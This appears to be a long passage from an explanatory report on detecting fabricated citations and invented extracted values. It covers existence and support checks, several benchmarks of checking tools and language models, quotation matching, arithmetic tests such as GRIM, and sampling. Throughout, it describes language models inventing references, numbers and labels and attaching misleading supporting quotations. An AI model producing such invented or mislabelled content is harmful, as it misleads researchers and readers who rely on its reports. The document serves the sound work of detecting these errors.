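An existence check compares a reference with independent records to find out whether the cited work exists. It doesn't depend on who or what wrote the reference, so it works the same way on a typing error as on a chatbot's invention. Several programs now run these checks automatically. In tests, the better ones catch most fabricated references but also flag many real ones.

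### The steps in order

A careful check goes like this:

1. Resolve the identifier. If the reference has a DOI or an arXiv number, look up where it leads.
2. Compare the registered title and authors with those in the reference.
3. If the identifier is missing, fails or leads to another work, search for the title in several indexes.
4. Record "not found" separately from "not checked". "Not found" means that every search ran and none located the work. "Not checked" means that at least one search failed, perhaps because a database refused the request.
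5. Have a person examine whatever remains.
6. Read the work to see whether it supports the claim.

Steps 1 to 5 make up the existence check, and step 6 is the support check. The early steps take little effort and settle most references, so people only have to check the difficult ones.

A citation can fail one check and still be real. The publisher ACM, for example, displays some identifiers that begin with 10.5555 and look like DOIs but never resolve because they are unregistered. Every index also lacks some real works. When an automated search fails, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) recommends searching the web and then checking the cited pages of the journal volume or proceedings. A Google Scholar entry alone does not prove that a work exists, because the site can create entries solely from citations.

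### An audit that flagged the wrong references

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, by the information systems researcher Kemal İlter, shows how badly an automated check can go wrong. Version 1, published in January 2026, reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. A reader asked how this figure fit with the paper's breakdown of failures. İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the figure in version 2, published in November.

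Version 1's software extracted references from PDF files and often lost the spaces between words. Its rule for recognizing a DOI accepted any run of letters, dots and slashes, so if the space after a DOI was missing, the software captured the following text too. For example, it joined the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340 to the word "URL" and a web address. The combined string did not resolve, and version 1 counted it as a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations in this group, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had lost their endings.

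These 154 were among the 939 citations that version 1 flagged. Another 737 of the flagged citations were entries that the software had failed to parse and so had not checked, but version 1 counted them as not found.

İlter later traced the 939 flagged citations back to the authors' own files and found that none was a fabrication. A reference in those files matched 731 of them, and the new software confirmed that 652 of these led to the cited work. The other 208 flagged citations matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

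Version 1 also missed the fabrications that did exist. Its software extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, although the results supposedly covered all 50. Those 16 papers contained a third of the references and 9 of the 13 fabrications that the re-audit found.

### What the re-audit found

For version 2, İlter read the reference lists from the source files that authors upload to arXiv, which avoids the problem of lost spaces. The new program looked up the identifiers in each reference and, if they did not confirm the reference, searched the indexes Crossref and OpenAlex. It scored how similar the cited title was to the title on record. It counted a score of at least 85 percent as a match, 50 to 85 percent as a partial match, and below 50 percent as a different work.

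With an 85 percent similarity threshold, a checker can accept a title that belongs to another paper. "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks" are the titles of two real papers and differ by four letters. The formula that Sakai and colleagues used gives them a similarity of 1 − 4/31, or 87 percent. İlter therefore also required every important word of five or more letters in the cited title to have a close match in the recorded title. A higher threshold would catch more altered titles, but it would also reject more real references with small typing errors.

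The program sorted the 9,281 references as follows:

| Automated result | References |
|---|---|
| Verified | 8,645 |
| Partial match | 277 |
| Web page, software or similar, not assessed | 261 |
| Real work with a faulty identifier | 41 |
| Not found | 37 |
| Identifier leads to another work, cited title not found | 12 |
| Not checked | 8 |

Excluding the web pages and the unchecked references leaves 9,012 references. İlter reviewed the 326 that matched only partially, were not found, or had identifiers that led to another work. Most were real works or items such as blog posts and theses. İlter classified 13 as fabricated, or 0.14 percent of the 9,012 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.25 percent). Eleven of the 13 came from two papers.

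The automated results were a poor guide to which references were fabricated. Only 5 of the 49 references in the "not found" and "leads to another work" groups were fabricated. The other 8 fabrications were among the partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. Counting those 49 references as the fabrications would have overstated the total almost fourfold and missed 8 of the 13 actual fabrications.

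The manual review has weaknesses too. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Claude, and no second person checked them independently. For 280 of the 326 references, İlter relied on the record the program had found and on general knowledge of the literature instead of searching again.

### How chimeric references get through

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric. One credits "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" to Zhang, Chen and Zhao at the EMNLP 2024 conference. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng and four colleagues published it in "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners" at the ACL 2024 conference. The words in the false title probably came from that paper's subtitle, which mentions alignment at the representation and prediction levels.

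The reference looks normal because its DOI has the correct form and the right prefix for the publisher. The DOI cannot lead to the cited paper, which does not exist. A search for the full title finds no exact match and may not bring up the real paper, since the two titles have little in common. A search for REPE and its subject can find the real paper, by Zhu and colleagues. Its title, authors, conference and DOI all differ from those in the reference, which is more than a single typo could explain.

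Two other chimeric references give the correct arXiv number of the work they distort. One cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but adds "with GPT-4" to the title and lists invented authors. The other cites CodeMixBench, a preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but adds two coauthors, alters the title and says it appeared at a conference called ICON. Someone who checked only that the arXiv number led to a real paper on the right subject would have accepted both false entries. Comparing the title and authors with the record exposes them.

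Comparing authors helps only if the search finds the right paper. When İlter searched again for the 326 doubtful references, the program also compared the surnames of the first three authors. It found 67 references whose titles matched a known work but whose authors differed, and only four were fabricated. Five of the nine chimeric references had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work.

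Surnames can also match when the first names are wrong. One chimeric reference credits "Ceyda Turan" and "Nora Andersen" with a paper whose real authors include Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. But a wrong author can be an ordinary error. One survey credited a Nature article by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.", apparently because a program picked up part of the name of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca.

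The re-audit has a limitation that İlter does not list. The program compared authors only for the 326 doubtful references, so the 8,645 verified ones could include real titles with invented authors. Denny and colleagues found a reference like this in the computing education literature. Its title and conference were real, but all four authors were wrong, and no paper in the proceedings started on the cited page. İlter's program would probably have verified it. Since models get the authors wrong more often than any other part of a reference, the true rate in the 50 surveys may well be above 0.14 percent.

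### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 good ones and 33 with problems, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a DOI that did not resolve.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
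|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones, so its precision was 32/(32 + 36), or 47 percent. HalluCiteChecker had the same precision but missed 15 problem references.

RefChecker's precision of 47 percent depends on the high share of bad references in this test, almost a third. Suppose an editor runs it on 10,000 references, of which 14 are fabricated, as in İlter's surveys. At the same rates, it would catch 14 × 32/33, or about 13.6, of the fabrications and flag 9,986 × 36/71, or about 5,063, of the good references. Its precision would be 13.6/5,077, or about 0.3 percent, and the editor would have to examine roughly 370 flagged references for every fabrication found.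 For half of the flags to be right, the tool could flag no more than about 14 of the good references.

The tools probably perform better in ordinary use than they did in this test. It covered only three documents, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one of them, so a single file that a tool read badly could have changed the results a lot. The tools also differ in what they count as a problem. RefChecker reports minor warnings as well as likely hallucinations, and Badalova and Mayr may have counted both as flags. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, usually found that it classed less than 1 percent of the references in conference papers as likely hallucinations. That would be impossible if the tool put half of all good references in that category.

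RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problem references, but the 33 also included ordinary errors, such as an outdated publication status. The result therefore does not show how often it would catch a wholly invented work.

In an actual audit, Denny and colleagues checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. They therefore checked about 15 references for each hallucination they confirmed.

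Some tests do not measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker on the website AtomGPT flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers, mostly because the authors did not match. But the test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The paper calls for a test that mixes real and fabricated references.

### Language models as checkers

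*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a larger test with 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were real. The others covered 14 types of hallucination, from placeholder names to titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Most of the checkers tested were language models that judged each reference without looking anything up.

The table shows how some of the checkers did on the main part of the test. The last two columns apply the same rates to 10,000 references, 14 of them fabricated.

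| Checker | Hallucinations caught | Good references flagged | Flags per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 430 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 510 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 1,550 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4,120 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4,790 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 7,020 | 0.2% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 380 | 3.6% |

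Database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more hallucinations, but the model also flagged more good references. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although individual databases often lack real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of false alarms more than tripled when it got a lookup tool. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack the work or a record contradicts the reference, and having a person check the rest.

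The combination in the last row avoids most of these false alarms. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater checks every reference first and passes only the ones it can't settle to the language model. This was the only approach that both caught nearly everything and rarely flagged good references. However, Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat its result as an upper limit. Even at these rates, about 27 of every 28 flags would be false alarms if fabrications were as rare as in İlter's surveys.

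The share of good references that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged rose from 41 to 76 percent when the cited papers were from 2024 or 2025, because the model treated unfamiliar papers as invented. The two newest Claude models in the test showed almost no such increase, but they may have memorized some of the papers.

These results are much better than those of Xu and colleagues, who found that 13 models classified only 38 percent of references correctly on average. Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. The choice of references probably matters more. Kim and colleagues took most of their real references from leading AI conferences, which models are likely to recognize, while Xu and colleagues' references may have been unusually difficult.

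*CiteAudit* (2026) also found a trade-off between missed fabrications and false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references as fabricated but missed more fabricated ones than the most sensitive systems did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most fabrications but also flagged many real references.

The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues tried treating a real paper cited with the wrong conference as an ordinary error, so that flagging it as a hallucination was a false positive. Under that scoring, bibtex-updater alone did better than the combination.

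### Whether the work supports the claim

None of these tools can detect when an author cites a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, an error people made long before chatbots. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 claims in medical writing with the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9 percent of such claims misrepresent the source in some way and that 8.0 percent do so seriously.

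In one minor error, an author reported 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, an author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. The claims date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not fall over that time.

Serious misrepresentations are about 30 times as common as hallucinated references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, although the first figure counts claims and the second counts references. These errors can also do great harm. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1980 letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. Many later papers cited the letter as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction, and all of those references would pass an existence check.

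Chatbots misrepresent real sources too. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical answers. They found that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

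The figures for whole responses are higher partly because a response usually makes several statements. If a response makes five statements and each has an independent 70 percent chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on open questions in biomedicine, checking separately whether the sources they cited existed and whether those sources supported the claims. Among 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real records, one model acting as a judge classified 15.9 percent as not supporting the claim, and another classified 10.6 percent that way. By the first judge's count, fewer than four in ten supported the claim fully, and most of the others supported part of it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have rejected some citations whose support was in the full text.

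Standards of support vary widely, and far more citations failed in the stricter test by Onweller and colleagues. A source can also be a poor choice even if it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that health information also has to suit its purpose, and an outdated study or one of a different group of patients may not.

### How well models judge support

Several of these figures depend on language models as judges, and people often disagree with such judges. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports. They agreed with the model judge 75 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its claim and 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85 percent of the disagreements about full support, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected, and this leniency makes citations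 look better than they are. Unclear claims caused part of the disagreement, since agreement on citations rose to 81 percent when one system with hard-to-interpret claims was excluded.

He and colleagues collected 1,444 citations from published information science papers to test models. Three experts labelled each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The models were scored with macro F1, which measures how many cases of each label a model finds and how often it is right when it gives that label. It then averages the results for the three labels, so that the many accurate citations don't dominate. Out of a maximum of 1, the best automated set-ups scored 0.69, and GPT-5-mini reached 0.75 when people had prepared the claims and picked the evidence. The final test used only 144 citations, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

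Part of the difficulty is finding the right passage. A sentence may make several claims, of which the cited work supports only one, so a search based on the whole sentence can miss the relevant evidence. In tests by He and colleagues, a model first rewrote the sentence to keep only the part that the reference was meant to support. This raised the share of relevant passages found from 50 to 64 percent, and the average score of the nine language models tested as judges rose from 0.47 to 0.56.

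Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, gave eight models the relevant passage for each citation, so the models did not have to search for it. The models had to sort 1,453 citations into correct ones and nine kinds of error. They had the most trouble identifying errors that required understanding the passage's meaning, such as citing a finding about Twitter as if it applied to all social media. Letting the models reason before answering raised macro F1 by an average of 13 points on this task, but by only 1.4 points when they just had to separate correct citations from incorrect ones. Most of the errors were deliberate distortions of correct citations, so the results may not apply to mistakes that authors make naturally.

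*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models also struggle to judge whether a legal authority supports a claim, even when they are given the authority to check. A reliable check of support would be valuable in cases like Prososki v. Regan, where half of the 20 problematic authorities were real and correctly cited.

Automated support checks are cheap enough for a single paper. The method of He and colleagues costs about 1.2 cents per citation, mainly because a model has to process the full text of every cited work. Checking a paper with 50 citations would cost about 60 cents, compared with about 4 cents per paper for an existence check in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans. Paying for experts' time is harder to avoid, because He and colleagues intend their program only to select citations for people to read. When there are too many to check, He and colleagues suggest starting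 with those that support a paper's main conclusions, its numbers or its choice of methods.

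## Tests of checking extracted values against the source

A single review can involve thousands of extracted values, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison with the source documents.

The blood pressure trial from the earlier example, with a few details added, shows what each check can do. Suppose its report contains this passage:

"64 people joined the treatment group. 4 dropped out, and we analysed the other 60. Mean systolic pressure was 138 mmHg at 12 weeks. 20 people rated the treatment from 1 to 5, with a mean rating of 3.45."

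A reviewer converts the PDF to plain text, and the conversion software misreads 3.45 as 3.47. A model then fills in six fields and supplies a quotation for each:

| Field | Value entered | Quotation supplied | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 64 | "64 people joined" | 64 |
| Dropouts | 4 | "4 dropped out" | 4 |
| People analysed | 64 | "64 people joined" | 60 |
| Serious adverse events | 4 | "4 dropped out" | Not reported |
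| SD at 12 weeks | 15 | "138 mmHg (SD 15) at 12 weeks" | Not reported |
| Mean rating | 3.47 | "a mean rating of 3.47" | 3.45 |

Only the first two entries are right.

### Finding the quotation

A program can search the converted text for each quotation. An exact search finds every quotation except the one for the standard deviation (SD), so it exposes the invented SD of 15, which would pass a range check.

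Exact searches also reject good quotations, because models change spacing and punctuation when they copy. Many systems therefore fall back on an approximate search. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes one for company filings. The program first looks for the whole quotation, ignoring differences in spacing. If that fails, it searches for the longest number in the quotation, and then for a passage that contains more than 55 percent of the quotation's words.

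This would let the program accept the invented SD again, because the longest number in its quotation, 138, is in the report and the program would not check for the 15. A safer rule would let the surrounding words vary but require the extracted number to appear in the matched passage.

The location of a match matters because the same number can easily appear elsewhere in a long document. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, search the full text of each solar cell paper for every number extracted from it and delete any they don't find. An efficiency of 21.3 percent passes if the paper contains 21.3, 0.213 or 21%. Accepting several forms keeps correct values that are written differently in the paper, but "21%" could easily match an unrelated number.

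In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) use position in the text to help check legal references that a model extracted from Italian tax judgments. If neither the wording nor a standard identifier matches, their program looks for the reference's number and then for its year within 100 characters of that number. This check could still confuse a law with a decree that has the same number and year.

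A test on 2,000 climate science papers measured how much quotation matching helps. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts, such as which atmospheric component a climate model uses, with a supporting quotation for each. They then compared two checks, one for whether the quotation was in the paper and one for whether it supported the fact:

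| Check applied | Facts kept | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,964 | 94.05% |
| Quotation is in the paper | 38,386 | 94.38% |
| Quotation supports the fact | 32,436 | 98.86% |
| Both | 31,095 | 98.88% |

Checking that the quotation appeared in the paper barely improved accuracy. Most of the errors came with real quotations that did not establish the fact, such as "64 people joined" for the number of people analysed. The full system first removed facts that didn't fit its categories. Quotation matching then rejected another 1,014 facts, of which 835 were correct. When a quotation is missing, it is therefore better to recheck the paper than to delete the value.

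The support check worked much better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash both ran it and judged the results, so part of the measured gain may come from using the same model for both. Human judgements suggest that the final accuracy is real. Three people assessed a sample of 1,000 facts and, by majority vote, judged 625 of the 631 that had passed every check to be correct. But about 73 percent of the facts that the support check removed in the full system were also correct. The facts were relations between named things, and the results may differ for numbers.

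### When the converted text is wrong

The rating of 3.47 passes even an exact search because the program searches the same faulty text that the model read. Conversion errors can cause a large share of extraction errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) cites a result in which GPT-4 extracted data with 68.8 percent accuracy from automatically converted PDFs and 100 percent accuracy when people selected the text by hand.

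One remedy is to give the model images of the pages. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* with budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka, whose PDFs often encode the regional language incorrectly. A model can still misread an image, but a checker who compares its answer with the page no longer depends on the PDF's faulty text.

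Adding more checks also helps less when they share the same faults. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with six layers of protection and argues that the share of errors that escape is the product of the shares each layer misses. By that rule, two checks that each miss 10 percent of errors would together miss only 1 percent. This holds only if the checks fail independently. If both miss the same 10 percent because they search the same bad text, the second adds nothing. The paper comes from a company that sells such software, and it illustrates its method with made-up figures for an imaginary insurer, so it provides no measured error rate.

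### What the number refers to

The quotation in the entry for serious adverse events is accurate, but the report never mentions adverse events. Agand calls this a "phantom metric", a real number with an invented label. To catch it, the program counts how many of the label's main words appear in the surrounding text (up to about 3,000 characters) and rejects the value if fewer than 30 percent do. None of "serious", "adverse" and "events" appears in the passage, so the program rejects the entry.

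The same check accepts 64 as the number of people analysed, because "people" and "analysed" both appear. It can detect a label that is missing from the document, but not a number matched to the wrong label when both labels are in the document. It can also reject correct values. The 4 would fail if the form called the dropouts "losses to follow-up", because the report uses a different term.

In Agand's test on company filings, the quotation and label checks together rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts, or 29.7 percent. Agand does not report how many of the 754 were wrong. The paper also describes the second check once as counting words and once as rereading the passage to confirm the number, the company and the period. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well either version works.

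Răduță and colleagues propose a stricter version for invoices that looks for an amount beside an expected label such as "Total:". This would work well for standard forms but less well for research papers, where the label and the number may be in different sentences.

A language model can also judge whether a number represents what it is claimed to represent. Agand tested this with pairs of financial answers, in which the model had to accept the correct answer and reject a deliberately altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 92 percent of the pairs right when the altered answer used a number from a neighbouring table cell, but only half when the alteration swapped a term or a unit, such as millions for billions. Each result is based on about a dozen pairs or fewer. A small model that Agand trained for this task got 75 percent right on the swapped terms, but in a larger test it also rejected 18.5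 percent of correct answers.

### Totals and impossible averages

Subtraction can catch a wrong number of people analysed. If 64 people joined and 4 dropped out, 60 should remain, but the model entered 64. The reviewer can use a mismatch like this to decide which values to check, but it is only a warning, because some trials deliberately analyse everyone who joined.

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) catches the wrong rating. Each of the 20 people gave a whole number from 1 to 5, so the ratings must add up to a whole number. A mean of 3.47 would require a total of 3.47 × 20 = 69.4, which is impossible. The closest possible means are 3.45 and 3.50, from totals of 69 and 70. The test does not depend on the converted text, so it can catch an error that the quotation search missed. It doesn't show whether the converter, the model or the trial's authors made the mistake.

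GRIM is most useful for small groups. With 20 answers, possible means are 0.05 apart, so an invented two-decimal mean would pass about one time in five. With 60 answers, it would pass about three times in five. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test catches nothing. It also can't help with a mean printed without decimals, such as 138.

Government budgets are well suited to arithmetic checks because they print totals at many levels. Aggarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the tables from seven volumes (1,054 pages) of Karnataka's 2020–21 budget documents. They checked whether items added up to the printed totals and whether totals that appeared in two places matched. The extracted data passed 1,952 of 2,311 checks (84 percent). The sums passed 80 percent of the time, and the repeated totals matched 96 percent of the time.

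These rates apply to whole sums, not individual numbers. One misread item is enough to make a long sum fail, so the share of wrong numbers may be much lower than 20 percent. However, a sum with two errors that cancel out would pass. The program also reports where each failure occurred, which reduces how much a person has to check. For one total on page 3, two of the four columns matched, so a person would need to check only the other two.

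Scientific formulas can serve the same purpose. The efficiency of a solar cell depends on its current, its voltage and a quantity called the fill factor. Under standard light, with the usual units, the formula is

efficiency = current × voltage × fill factor / 100.

A solar cell's efficiency can be calculated from its current, voltage and fill factor. For example, a current of 24, a voltage of 1.1 and a fill factor of 80 give an efficiency of 21.1 percent. If a paper describes several cells and the model takes the voltage from the wrong one, the calculated efficiency will usually not match the reported one. Shabih and colleagues discard any record in which the two differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. They found that 99.6 percent of the AI-extracted records satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2 percent of 40,640 records that people had entered in an older database. The comparison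 favors the AI because the system had already removed the records that failed. Some of the human entries were also averages over several cells, which need not fit the formula exactly.

Arithmetic checks cannot catch invented figures that agree with one another. Suppose the form also asked for the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. A model that has already entered an SD of 15 could enter 1.94, which is 15/√60. The two figures would agree, although the report gives neither. A model could also fill in a missing total by adding up items it had misread.

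### Allowing for missing values

Two of the six entries should have said "not reported", but models do not always give that answer even when the form allows it. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, phrased their questions to make abstaining easier. For example, they asked whether a study had collected data on falls in the laboratory before asking for details.

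Two of the researchers separately asked ChatGPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. Of the 484 answers, 92.4 percent were right and 5.2 percent contained false information. False answers were more common when the paper did not report the information. The two runs received the same grade 98.2 percent of the time when the information was in the paper, but only 77.2 percent when it was missing. Running the extraction twice could therefore help find invented values, as it does with invented references.

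An answer of "not reported" comes with no quotation to search for, so a model that overlooks the dropouts and gives this answer would pass every check described so far. To catch the omission, someone has to search the document for the missing item or extract it again.

### Extracting everything twice

Systematic reviewers have long had two people extract the same data independently and settle their differences. Single extraction is error-prone. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (2016) cites an estimate that about 30 percent of values had some discrepancy, however small. Adding a second person reduces errors only slightly. Jensen and colleagues cite error rates of 17.7 percent for one extractor and 14.5 percent for two.

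Their own study concludes that ChatGPT-4o can replace the second person because it met their preset standard of at least 80 percent right and less than 10 percent false. But they compared its answers only with data that two people had already agreed on, which does not show how many of one person's errors the model would have caught. The model's 5.2 percent is also hard to compare with the human error rates, which come from another study.

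Researchers can also check one model's answers against another's. Gong and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same data. When the models agreed, their answers were 94 percent accurate, and the rate of invented values fell from about 2.5 percent to 0.25 percent.

That is a large improvement, but smaller than one would expect if the models' errors were independent. If each model invented 2.5 percent of its values at random, both would invent a value for the same field only 0.06 percent of the time (0.025 × 0.025), and the two values would rarely match. The actual rate was about four times as high, probably because the models tended to invent values for the same fields, such as those that the papers left out. The comparison is rough because the summary does not include the study's exact method for counting inventions.

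Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, tried the same approach with newer models on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 384 fields, at a total cost of $3.22. Both were fully right in 315 fields (82 percent), partly right in 28 and wrong in 15. Their grades differed in the other 26.

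The paper's main result is that at least one model was fully right in 365 fields, or 95.1 percent, but its table adds up to only 339, or 88.3 percent.

A reviewer who compared the two models' answers would have noticed the 26 fields with different grades. The 43 fields in which both were partly right or both wrong are a bigger problem, because a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both models make. Most of the errors were omissions of minor details, though, which do less harm than invented numbers.

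When one model reviews its own work, accuracy improves less on simple items. In the test by Oami and colleagues, self-review raised accuracy on background information by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

### People who check the model's work

Most of these systems leave doubtful cases to a person, but it is much less clear how many errors people then catch. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four reviewers check information that two small models had extracted from vehicle recall notices against the notices themselves. The reviewers judged the information fully correct in 98.6 percent of 720 ratings. That is a good result for the models, but without a separate answer key, the test can't show how many wrong values the reviewers accepted.

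Megahed and colleagues also asked 21 researchers to check information extracted from 45 of their own papers. The researchers rated every summary correct or mostly correct but found problems in some of the classifications and mathematical expressions. Authors should be better at this kind of checking than most reviewers, because they already know what their papers say.

A larger study suggests that many errors survive checking. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, AI-assisted extraction was 91.0 percent accurate for 9,341 items from 63 studies. Vivekanantha and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study and say that people had verified the output of Claude models. If this is the same study, about 840 items were still wrong after a person had checked them. The checkers may have introduced some of those errors.

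A better test would plant known errors among the extracted values and count how many the checkers accept. Agand's program already makes realistic errors by swapping numbers between neighbouring cells, so this test should not be hard to set up.

Thorough checking also takes time. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* reports a 2021 test of ExaCT, an extraction tool that predates chatbots. People took a median of 13.8 minutes per trial to correct the tool's output, compared with 16.4 minutes to extract the data by hand. Better models leave less to correct, and exact locations should make values faster to find, but someone still has to read each passage.

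### How much a spot check can show

When there are too many values to check, a reviewer can draw a random sample. If a share p of all values is wrong, the chance that a sample of n values contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate p is 1 percent and a reviewer checks n = 300 values, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A reviewer who finds none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. Finding one error raises it to about 1.6 percent.

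A dataset of 10,000 values with an error rate just under 1 percent would still contain almost 100 wrong values, and the sample does not show which ones they are. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every error. If the checker misses one in five, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.25 percent.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from individual values, not whole documents. Checking whole documents is faster because fewer have to be opened, but it can miss errors that are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose there are 1,000 documents with 10 values each, and faulty PDF conversion has ruined every value in 20 of them. A random sample of 300 values would almost certainly include at least one error. A random sample of 30 whole documents also contains 300 values, but it would miss all 20 bad documents 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰).

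A random sample of all values may also include few of the values most likely to be invented. If the documents lack the information for only 5 percent of the fields, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of those fields. Reviewers can't know in advance exactly which fields these are, but they often know which items tend to be missing from papers, such as SDs at later time points, and can sample those separately. If a random sample of 60 such values contained no errors, the error rate for that group would be below about 5 percent.
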